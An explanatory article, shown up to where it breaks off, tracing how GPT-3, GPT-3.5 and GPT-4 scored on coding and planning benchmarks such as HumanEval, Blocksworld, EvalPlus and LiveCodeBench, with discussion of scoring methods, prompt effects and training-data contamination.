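# Planning and code generation in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: what was new, and how far it generalised

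## Which models are being compared, and what counts as planning or coding?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models (LLMs) that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and people can prompt it to answer questions, write code or propose a plan. In those two years, researchers tested both models heavily on writing working programs and on finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. These tests led to the claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do things that earlier models could not. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the claim is now a historical one. Whether it is true depends partly on test scores and partly on which models count as earlier and how low a score must be to justify saying that a model "could not" do a task.

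### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

This line of models starts with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix and a second web collection 22%, and the rest came from two sets of books and English Wikipedia. The mix had no dedicated set of code, so GPT-3 must have learned most of its programming from code on web pages.

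Brown and colleagues also showed how to use such a model without retraining it. In few-shot prompting, the user places some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting uses only an instruction.

Without further training, GPT-3 continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks, so OpenAI developed InstructGPT. An early version reached customers in January 2021, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full method. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. Contractors then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement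 learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did not change GPT-3's architecture and needed little data: about 13,000 prompts for the imitation step and a little over 30,000 for each of the other two.

OpenAI thought this training mostly did not teach GPT-3 anything new. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes it as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. That figure doesn't show whether any particular skill was new, but Ouyang and colleagues' observations about code fit OpenAI's view. InstructGPT would summarise code and answer questions about it when told to, which GPT-3 could also do with more careful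 prompting.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, created Codex by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their code. The largest Codex had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters but was much better at programming, so the right data mattered more than size for this skill. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from an already trained language model made training quicker but did not improve the result.

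GPT-3.5 combined the two routes. OpenAI had not announced it before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, as AIwire (2022) reported at the time, and then described it as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI has since taken down its index of these models, but scuttle.klotz.me preserves the part on GPT-3.5, from which most of this family tree comes:

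| Model name | Built from | Family |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | training on general text | GPT-3 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 plus instruction training | GPT-3 |
| code-davinci-002 | new training on text and code | GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 plus instruction training | GPT-3.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | an improved text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | an improved text-davinci-003, adapted for chat | GPT-3.5 |

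The first ChatGPT model also belongs in this group. OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, using the InstructGPT method and dialogues in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns. OpenAI never published the size of the GPT-3.5 models or the share of code in their data, which limits what anyone can infer from comparing them. Comparing text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002 comes close to isolating the effect of instruction training, but no pair of public models isolates the effect of the added code, because the training text changed at the same time.

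GPT-4 followed in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it is a Transformer, the usual network design for LLMs, trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then tuned with RLHF. It accepts images as well as text. OpenAI withheld its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Without these details, outsiders can't confirm the common view that GPT-4's gains came from scale, though it may be right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, says that GPT-3.5 was a "test run" of a rebuilt training system. It also attributes GPT-4's capabilities mainly to the initial training on text, noting that RLHF lowered its exam scores unless special effort was made to prevent this.

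### Where "earlier" ends

In OpenAI's index, GPT-3.5 begins with code-davinci-002, and the earlier models are GPT-3, the InstructGPT models built on GPT-3, and the Codex of 2021. Researchers have not all followed this boundary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts text-davinci-002 as GPT-3.5. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), from the group centred on Arizona State University that ran the best-known planning tests, lists the same model as "Instruct-GPT3" and uses the plain name GPT-3.5 only for ChatGPT. Both labels are reasonable, because the model had a GPT-3.5 base but received InstructGPT-style training and was in use before the name GPT-3.5 was public.

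Classifying text-davinci-002 as GPT-3 rather than GPT-3.5 can make a large gain almost disappear. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle explained below, GPT-3 solved 1% of Valmeekam and colleagues' problems when given one example, text-davinci-002 solved 6.8%, ChatGPT 6.1%, and a model listed as "Instruct-GPT3.5" 9%. If text-davinci-002 is a GPT-3.5 model, the new generation began with almost seven times the old success rate. If it is a GPT-3 model, the old generation had already reached 6.8%, slightly above ChatGPT and slightly below Instruct-GPT3.5.

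The model behind a name could also change after release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, gpt-3.5-turbo always pointed to the version the company currently recommended. The plain name gpt-4 worked the same way. Two papers that report on "GPT-4" without giving a dated version, such as gpt-4-0314, may therefore have tested different models.

The original models are gone, too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set their retirement for January 4, 2024, with davinci-002 to replace davinci, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to replace text-davinci-001, -002 and -003. The latter replacement therefore covers models on both sides of the boundary. Kwa and colleagues had to test these substitutes, relying on OpenAI's assurance that they perform as well as the originals. However, the web crawl used to train GPT-3 covered 2016 to 2019, whereas OpenAI's *davinci-002* gives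 a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. A recent test of "GPT-3" may therefore involve a model whose training data already included the coding problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021.

### What a coding task is

In the basic coding task, the model receives the opening line of a function and a short description in English, called a docstring, and has to write the code. One problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 from Chen and colleagues, is to add up all the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. A test program runs the model's function on several inputs and passes it only if every output is right. HumanEval uses these checks, called unit tests, for all its problems.

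Comparing a model's code with a reference solution is unreliable because many different programs can compute the same thing. Chen and colleagues tried a standard measure of textual similarity and found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. Unit tests avoid this problem, but they cover only some inputs, so a function can pass them all and still fail on an untested input.

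### What a planning task is

"Planning" is a looser word than "coding". An LLM asked for a wedding plan will produce something sensible, which a friendly reader will probably accept. Valmeekam and colleagues object that such requests mostly draw on knowledge of which actions exist, and barely test the harder part, which is ordering the actions so that each is possible when its turn comes and none undoes the effects of another. Classical planning problems supply the actions in advance and test the ordering.

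Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, a planning benchmark for LLMs, write a classical planning problem as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the starting state and G the goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the available actions. Every action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), the facts that must hold before it; add effects add(*a*), the facts it makes true; and delete effects del(*a*), the facts it makes false. Treat a state *s* as the set of facts true at that moment. Then *a* is possible only if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and it produces the state

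*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. A plan is valid if every action in it is possible at its turn and the last state contains everything in G. Nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance.

In Blocksworld a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. A block is "clear" if nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it, and the hand can take only clear blocks. Suppose block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. Four actions do it:

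| Action | Why it is possible | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| unstack A from B | A is on B, A is clear, the hand is empty | hand holds A; B is on the table and clear |
| put down A | the hand holds A | A and B are on the table, both clear; the hand is empty |
| pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | hand holds B; A is on the table and clear |
| stack B on A | the hand holds B, A is clear | B is on A; the hand is empty |

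The shortcut "pick up B, stack B on A" fails at the first step because A is still on top of B, so B is not clear and the hand cannot pick it up. The plan still looks plausible because it names the right blocks and ends with the right action. Since a plan can read well and still fail, these tests do not rely on readers to judge whether it works.

They leave it to a plan validator, usually a program called VAL. It needs the problem in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard notation in the field. The first action of the valid plan looks like this in PDDL:

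```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (arm-empty))))
```

Question marks indicate variables; here ?x is A and ?y is B. The lines with "not" are the delete effects. A validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan, checking each action's preconditions and updating the state by the rule above. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Given "pick up B" as a first step, it reports that the precondition "B is clear" does not hold. Given only "unstack A from B, put down A", it reports that every step is legal but the goal is not met. When the LLM answers in English, a translation program first matches its sentences to PDDL actions.

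A validator, like a unit test, checks whether an answer works, not whether it resembles a reference answer. In one *PlanBench* problem, GPT-4 used six steps where four would do, moving a red block unnecessarily, but the plan still counts as a success because it works. Unit tests can leave cases unchecked, but a classical plan has only one starting state and one outcome, so a plan that passes validation is correct for the problem as described.

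### Three readings of "earlier models could not"

The most modest claim is that scores rose. Supporting it requires testing the models on the same problems, with comparable prompts and clear labels. Higher scores alone don't imply a new ability.

A stronger reading is that earlier models showed no measurable trace of the ability. A score of zero does not prove that the ability was absent. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all of 100 problems, with one attempt at each, about one time in twenty. When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores from those of smaller models, it found very low pass rates "difficult or impossible to estimate", so it left out problems that some of the models never solved. A zero can also result from the benchmark or the prompt. Chen and colleagues' GPT models scored close to 0% on HumanEval, although their early experiments had shown GPT-3 writing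 simple programs from docstrings.

"Could not" may also mean that no earlier model was reliable enough to use, which depends on high success rates rather than first successes. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. They model the chance of success as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon at 50% success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. For o3, a 2025 OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, that would imply an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes. They had too few tasks to estimate a 95% horizon confidently.

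The readings can lead to very different conclusions from the same Blocksworld scores. Text-davinci-002 solved 6.8% of the problems, a real gain on GPT-3's 1%. But GPT-3's 1% is six problems out of 600, so GPT-3 already had a trace of the ability unless all six were lucky guesses. Text-davinci-002 still failed about fourteen times in fifteen, which is too often for it to be useful as a planner on its own.

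## How much better did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short programs?

HumanEval is OpenAI's set of 164 small Python problems. By OpenAI's figures, a GPT-3-type model solved none of them on the first attempt, GPT-3.5 solved 48% and GPT-4 solved 67%. Much of the improvement over GPT-3 had already come with Codex, a 2021 model, and a single model's score could vary by more than twenty points depending on how people ran the test.

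### How HumanEval keeps score

Chen and colleagues wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. Borrowed problems would have tested memory as much as skill. Each problem has 7.7 unit tests on average, and the difficulty varies widely. Codex wrote a correct function 90% of the time when asked to add one to every number in a list, and 17% of the time when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions. It succeeded about 0.5% of the time when given a function that scrambles text by rotating groups of three characters and asked to write one that unscrambles it.

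The success rates are fractions because an LLM does not always give the same answer. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest token. HumanEval scores therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs, count the *c* that pass, and compute

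pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from the *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* that all fail. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of picking only failures. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs and 21 ways to choose five failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all 164 problems.

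A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, would give 0.83. Chen and colleagues rejected it as biased because treating the observed 30% as the true rate makes the result too low on average. They also generated 200 programs per problem to keep the estimates steady.

Rare successes count for more when *k* is large. At a success rate of 0.5%, a model has a 39% chance of solving the unscrambling problem at least once in 100 attempts.

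### The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

In the best-known sequence of pass@1 scores, the first three rows come from an OpenAI paper by Chen and colleagues, and the rest come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

| Model | Year | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model with 12 billion parameters | 2021 | 0% |
| GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters | 2021 | 11.4% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 2021 | 28.8% |
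| PaLM, from Google | 2022 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 67.0% |

Chen and colleagues credit the zero at the top to "GPT-3" in their summary, but the only size they name with it is 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest Codex. Their main results do not include the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's old and new models through the same tests before OpenAI retired the old ones. The full GPT-3 also scored 0.0%, an early InstructGPT model 0.1% and text-davinci-001 0.6%.

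These models could write some working programs, though. Zheng and colleagues also tested them on MBPP, a set of short crowd-sourced Python problems, with three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 solved 4.6% of these and text-davinci-001 solved 11.9%. The problems differ from HumanEval's, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-3 may have scored zero on HumanEval partly because the prompt included no examples.

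GPT-4's 67.0% is the score of the base model before RLHF, not the version ChatGPT users had. OpenAI does not say which GPT-3.5 model scored 48.1%. It was probably code-davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model, which scored 47.0% in *CodeT*, a Microsoft study (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

The benchmark has only 164 problems, so small differences in score mean little. A score of 67% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. PaLM and Codex were four problems apart, which is effectively a tie. GPT-4 solved about 31 more problems than GPT-3.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

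The arrival of GPT-3.5 was less abrupt than the GPT-4 report makes it look, because the report compares OpenAI's models with PaLM, the best language model from another developer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's code models under the same conditions. Code-cushman-001 scored 33.5%, code-davinci-001 39.0% and code-davinci-002 47.0%. Only code-davinci-002 counts as GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's index, and it gained eight points on code-davinci-001, compared with a gap of five and a half points between the two older models. Scores rose more within the GPT-3.5 family. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 scored 29.3% and its successor, text-davinci-003, scored 57.6%.

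### How much of the gain came from code in the training data?

The clearest evidence comes from comparing Codex with the GPT model it was built from. Both had 12 billion parameters, but Codex was trained further on 100 billion tokens of Python from GitHub, which raised the score from 0% to 28.8%. Chen and colleagues also trained a Codex with 12 million parameters, a thousandth of the size, and even this solved 2.0% of the problems. The larger GPT model had plenty of capacity for simple programming but had been trained on too little code.

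Results from GPT-J and its smaller relative GPT-Neo also suggest that training on code improves programming ability. Their developers trained both on a general text collection that was 8% GitHub code. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 6.4% of the problems at the first attempt and 21% within 100 attempts, while GPT models of similar size stayed near zero on both measures. The rest of the training text differed too, so this comparison isolates the effect of code less well. Still, a modest share of code was evidently enough to give a general language model some weak programming ability.

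Once models were trained on code, larger ones scored higher. Codex scored 13.2% with 300 million parameters, 21.4% with 2.5 billion and 28.8% with 12 billion. Training on code that more closely resembled the test also raised the score. GitHub files contain a lot besides self-contained functions, so Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 problems that asked for such functions, from programming contests and the test runs of open-source projects. They discarded the problems that Codex could not solve in 100 attempts and trained it further on the rest. The resulting model, Codex-S, scored 37.7% with the same 12 billion parameters.

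GPT-3's failure on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence about what LLMs of its time could do. It is harder to tell whether training on code also explains the further gains of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing how much of their training data was code.

Codex was much worse at following longer instructions. Chen and colleagues built artificial problems by chaining simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, Codex would solve a task with five operations only a sixteenth as often as a task with one. A human programmer who can chain two such operations can normally chain ten, but Codex's performance on short functions was a poor guide to its performance on longer ones.

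### One attempt or a hundred

Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval (72.3% in the paper's detailed results), slightly more than GPT-4 later solved with one attempt. This does not make Codex as good as GPT-4, because pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes the tests. A programmer who asks for a function needs one answer and usually has no such tests for choosing among 100 programs.

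To choose among a model's programs without using the official tests, Chen and colleagues took the one to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. This raised Codex-S's score from 37.7% to 44.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 77.5%.

CodeT, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, does much better by having the model write tests too. For each problem, the model writes 100 programs and then, from a separate prompt, up to 500 tests, each consisting of an input and the output the model expects. Many of these tests are wrong. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns a program from the group with the highest score.

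Multiplying the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass guards against faulty tests. In one case, the task was to check whether all numbers in a list lie below a threshold. A group of 30 programs passed 226 of the model's tests, and a group of 61 programs passed 218. The smaller group wrongly handled numbers equal to the threshold, and some of the tests contained the same mistake. Counting tests alone would have picked the smaller group, but multiplying gave the larger group almost twice the score (61 × 218 against 30 × 226). The method relies on correct programs agreeing while wrong ones fail in different ways. It fails when many programs misread the task in the same way, as happened with an ambiguously worded problem about adding the first and last values of a list.

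CodeT, using 100 programs and hundreds of tests for each problem, raised code-davinci-002's score from 47.0% to 65.8%, about the same as GPT-4's with a single attempt. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that ChatGPT solved 69.4% of the problems with one randomly drawn program, and that at least one of 100 programs was correct for 94.0%. GPT-3.5 could therefore already produce a correct program for nearly every HumanEval problem, but not dependably. GPT-4's improvement on this benchmark was mostly in reliability.

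With CodeT, the older code-davinci-001 scored 50.2%, slightly more than the GPT-3.5 model code-davinci-002 scored without it.

### Harder problems

HumanEval's problems are small. OpenAI also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, using the chat version of each.

| LeetCode level | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-4 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (41 problems) | 12 | 31 |
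| Medium (80 problems) | 8 | 21 |
| Hard (45 problems) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4 solved more than two and a half times as many easy and medium problems as GPT-3.5, a much larger ratio than on HumanEval. It still failed about three-quarters of the medium problems. GPT-4 solved three hard problems and GPT-3.5 solved none, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the models. If they were equally good, all three successes would go to GPT-4 by chance one time in eight.

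Codeforces, which runs timed programming contests, was harder still. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a rating of 392 and GPT-3.5 a rating of 260, both below the 5th percentile of human contestants. OpenAI used ten recent contests with about six problems each, allowed ten attempts per problem and simulated every contest 100 times. For each simulation, it calculated the rating at which a contestant who kept getting those results would settle, then averaged these ratings. About half of the simulations ended with no problem solved and a rating of zero, which pulled the averages down somewhat. Both models' ratings varied widely, reaching around 1300 for GPT-4 and 1000 for GPT-3.5 in their best contests.

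The improvement from Codex to GPT-3.5 looks larger on contest-style problems than on HumanEval. APPS collects problems from coding websites and sorts them into introductory, interview and competition levels. Chen and colleagues measured first-attempt scores of 4.1%, 0.14% and 0.02% for Codex at these levels, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured 27.2%, 5.1% and 1.8% for code-davinci-002. The two teams used different prompts, and Codex ran at a temperature that lowered its first-attempt scores, so the true gap is probably smaller.

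### Why the same model has several scores

GPT-4's published HumanEval scores from 2023 range from 65% to 88%. *Measuring Code Generation Abilities of GPT-4 in 10+ Languages*, a blog post written soon after the model's release, reports one of the lowest scores and one of the highest. The table compares its results with those of OpenAI, Liu and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues.

| Source | Conditions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
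|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no example, GPT-4 before RLHF | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| *Measuring Code Generation Abilities of GPT-4 in 10+ Languages* | no example, chat versions | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| *Measuring Code Generation Abilities of GPT-4 in 10+ Languages* | one example, chat versions | 73.2% | 83.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | likeliest token at each step, chat versions | 73.2% | 88.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | no example, March 2023 versions | 53.9% | 66.3% |
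| Zheng and colleagues | no example, June 2023 versions | 80.0% | 66.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | no example, November 2023 versions | 61.4% | 84.6% |

Differences in prompts account for some of the spread. HumanEval was made for models that continue a text, so the test program joins the model's output to the opening line of the function. A chat model tends to write the whole function, including that line, and the combined text may not run. One worked example shows the model that it should write only the body. In the blog post, adding such an example raised GPT-4's score by 18 points.

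The post's results in other programming languages also look odd, probably for the same reason. GPT-4 solved 78% of the problems in Java but only 7% in C#, a fairly similar language in which the older code-davinci-002 solved 45%. It is more likely that GPT-4's C# answers came in a form the test program could not use than that GPT-4 was so much worse at C#.

This can also affect base models. Code-davinci-002 scored 47.0% in the CodeT study but only 24.2% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, which gave no credit for answers in the wrong form. The original GPT-3 was also a base model, so its score of 0.0% in those tests may understate its ability.

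The sampling method has a smaller effect. When Liu and colleagues made ChatGPT choose the most likely token at every step, it scored 73.2%, about four points more than when it sampled at a high temperature. A low temperature is usually better for a single attempt. A higher one is better for pass@100, because extra attempts help little if the programs are nearly identical.

OpenAI also kept updating the models under the same names. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 53.9% on HumanEval in its March version, 80.0% in June and 61.4% in November. The June version beat that month's GPT-4 by almost 14 points. But the June update also lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score on competition mathematics from 33.4% to 20.4%, so it did not improve the model generally.

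Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy LeetCode problems and submitted the answers unedited. The share that worked fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Many people took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but with the marks removed, the June version solved more problems than the March one.

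GPT-4 thus led GPT-3.5 on HumanEval by 3 to 23 points, except in one pair of versions, where it scored lower. The 19-point lead in OpenAI's report is toward the upper end of that range. GPT-4 was still most likely the better programmer, since it came out ahead in six of the seven comparisons and by a wide margin on LeetCode. The gap between both models and the original GPT-3 is much too large for differences in prompts or versions to explain.

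### HumanEval today

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 90% in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 92% a month later, leaving about 13 of the 164 problems unsolved. At that level, a lead of two or three points is only a few problems, and Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of the reference solutions. Many of the problems and their solutions have also spread across the web, where they can end up in later models' training data. Developers have moved on to harder tests, but HumanEval remains useful for small models and for historical comparisons, because few other coding tests cover every generation from GPT-3 on.

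## Did the coding gains survive stricter tests, new problems and real software?

GPT-4 kept its lead over GPT-3.5 when researchers added more tests to HumanEval and when they used contest problems too recent to be in either model's training data. Its scores were lower under both conditions, and very low on harder contest problems. Working from a single prompt, both models resolved few of the issues reported in real software, about one in 600 for GPT-3.5 and about one in 75 for a late-2023 version of GPT-4. With tools for searching, editing and running the code, that same version of GPT-4 resolved one in eight.

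### More tests for the same problems

Liu and colleagues give an example of a bug in ChatGPT's code that HumanEval's tests missed. The task was to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function found and sorted them, but its last line turned the result into a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. The output happened to be in the right order for HumanEval's inputs, but not when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

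Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find such bugs automatically. It generates new test inputs in two stages. In the first, ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some of the existing inputs and a request for more difficult ones, and writes about 30 "seed" inputs per problem. An LLM is useful here because many functions accept only certain kinds of input, such as palindromes, which randomly generated text would almost never match.

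ChatGPT is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs, so an ordinary program generates the rest in a second stage called type-aware mutation. It picks an input at random and changes it according to its data type. It can add one to a number or subtract one from it, remove or repeat part of a string, or remove, repeat or alter an item in a list. The seed 6, 8, 1 might become 6, 8, 2 or 6, 8, 8, 1. The program adds each valid new input to the pool, where it can be changed again, until there are about 1,000 inputs per problem. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote explicit conditions, such as "*n* must be positive", and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks them.

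EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. The comparison only works if the reference is right, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions, including the 18 faulty ones. One of these was a date checker that rejected December 31, 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets. None of HumanEval's tests had exposed the mistake.

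HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per problem, compared with the 9.6 that Liu and colleagues counted in the original HumanEval. For the results in the table, each model chose the most likely token at every step.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Share of passing programs that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 71.3% | 67.1% | 6% |
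| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 73.2% | 64.6% | 12% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 12.2% | 10.4% | 15% |

Using stricter tests, Liu and colleagues found that about one in seven of the GPT-4 and ChatGPT programs that had passed HumanEval were wrong. GPT-4's score fell from 145 to 125 of 164 problems, and its lead over ChatGPT shrank from 15 percentage points to 13. But GPT-J, from 2021, lost much the same proportion. Weak tests had inflated the scores of old and new models about equally, so they can't explain the improvement from one to the other. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-3 or Codex, though GPT-3 had already scored zero, so stricter tests could not have lowered its score.

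The one relevant change in ranking was that two open models from 2023, Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama, moved ahead of ChatGPT. WizardCoder led by only two problems, and it fell behind when the models sampled their answers at random (54.5% against ChatGPT's 62.5%). Phind's lead held up better. Both models came out after GPT-3.5, so neither result affects GPT-3.5's comparison with earlier models.

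ChatGPT could still solve nearly every HumanEval problem under the extra tests when given enough attempts. With 100 programs per problem, they lowered its score only from 94.0% to 91.1%.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per problem that were nearly as effective, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them. The most useful tests were those that had already exposed other models' mistakes, which suggests that different LLMs tend to fail on the same inputs. Neither set covers every possible input, which would require a machine-checked proof.

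### Problems published after the training cutoff

Extra tests don't address contamination, since a memorised solution will pass them too. OpenAI gave a training cutoff of September 2021 for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and for that month's GPT-3.5, so later problems were probably new to both. Also in March 2023, Horace He posted a small experiment with the easiest problems on Codeforces, the contest website. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

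Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger version in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They used 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used 765 pre-cutoff and 72 post-cutoff problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

A fall in success at the training cutoff suggests memorisation, because a model that works problems out should do equally well on old and new ones if they are equally hard. But the new problems may be harder, so Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign. They counted how often each problem's name or number appears in public code on GitHub. A problem that appears often is easier to memorise, but only if that code existed when OpenAI collected its training data. Memorisation should therefore make success rise with the number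 of appearances for problems published before the cutoff, but not for those published after it.

For each model and period, they fitted the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · GitHub presence,

where *p* is the chance of passing a test case and GitHub presence is the logarithm of the number of copies. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of passing. On Codeforces, one more unit of GitHub presence raised GPT-4's odds by 4.5% before the cutoff and by 0.0% after it. For a problem with a 20% chance of success, a rise of 4.5% in the odds means a chance of 20.7%, which is small, though it adds up for problems with very many copies. The later sample was large enough to rule out an effect of the earlier size.

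The evidence on GPT-3.5 is weaker. Its odds rose by 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after it, but these figures are too imprecise to show that the link weakened. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen more recent problems during later training. They also tried text-davinci-002, but it passed less than 1% of problems, too few to analyse.

The result was starker on Project Euler, where neither model solved any puzzle published after the training cutoff. For earlier puzzles, each unit of GitHub presence raised GPT-4's odds of a correct answer by 47.8%. These results reflect memorisation more than programming ability, because Roberts and colleagues asked for the final number rather than a program. A number is easy to memorise, and many of the puzzles are close to impossible without running code.

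Scores could fall after a cutoff for reasons other than memorisation, since the problems' topics or wording may change, and so may the tests. On Codeforces, the typical input in the public example tests grew from 18 characters to 38. When Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the models did no better on problems with more copies on GitHub, which fits memorisation poorly. Harder problems also had lower pass rates both before and after the cutoff, as they would for human programmers, so recall alone can't explain the results.

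### LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) keep collecting new problems for the benchmark *LiveCodeBench* from the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder. They label each problem with its publication date, so anyone testing a model can leave out problems published before the model's training cutoff. The problems have about 17 tests each, and Jain and colleagues exclude those that even the best models of the time had little chance of solving.

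The main comparison covers 349 problems from September 2023 to May 2024. The GPT-4 version tested was released in June 2023, so its training data cannot have included these problems.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 53.4% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 78.4% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 84.4% | 24.0% | 0.5% | 36.3% |

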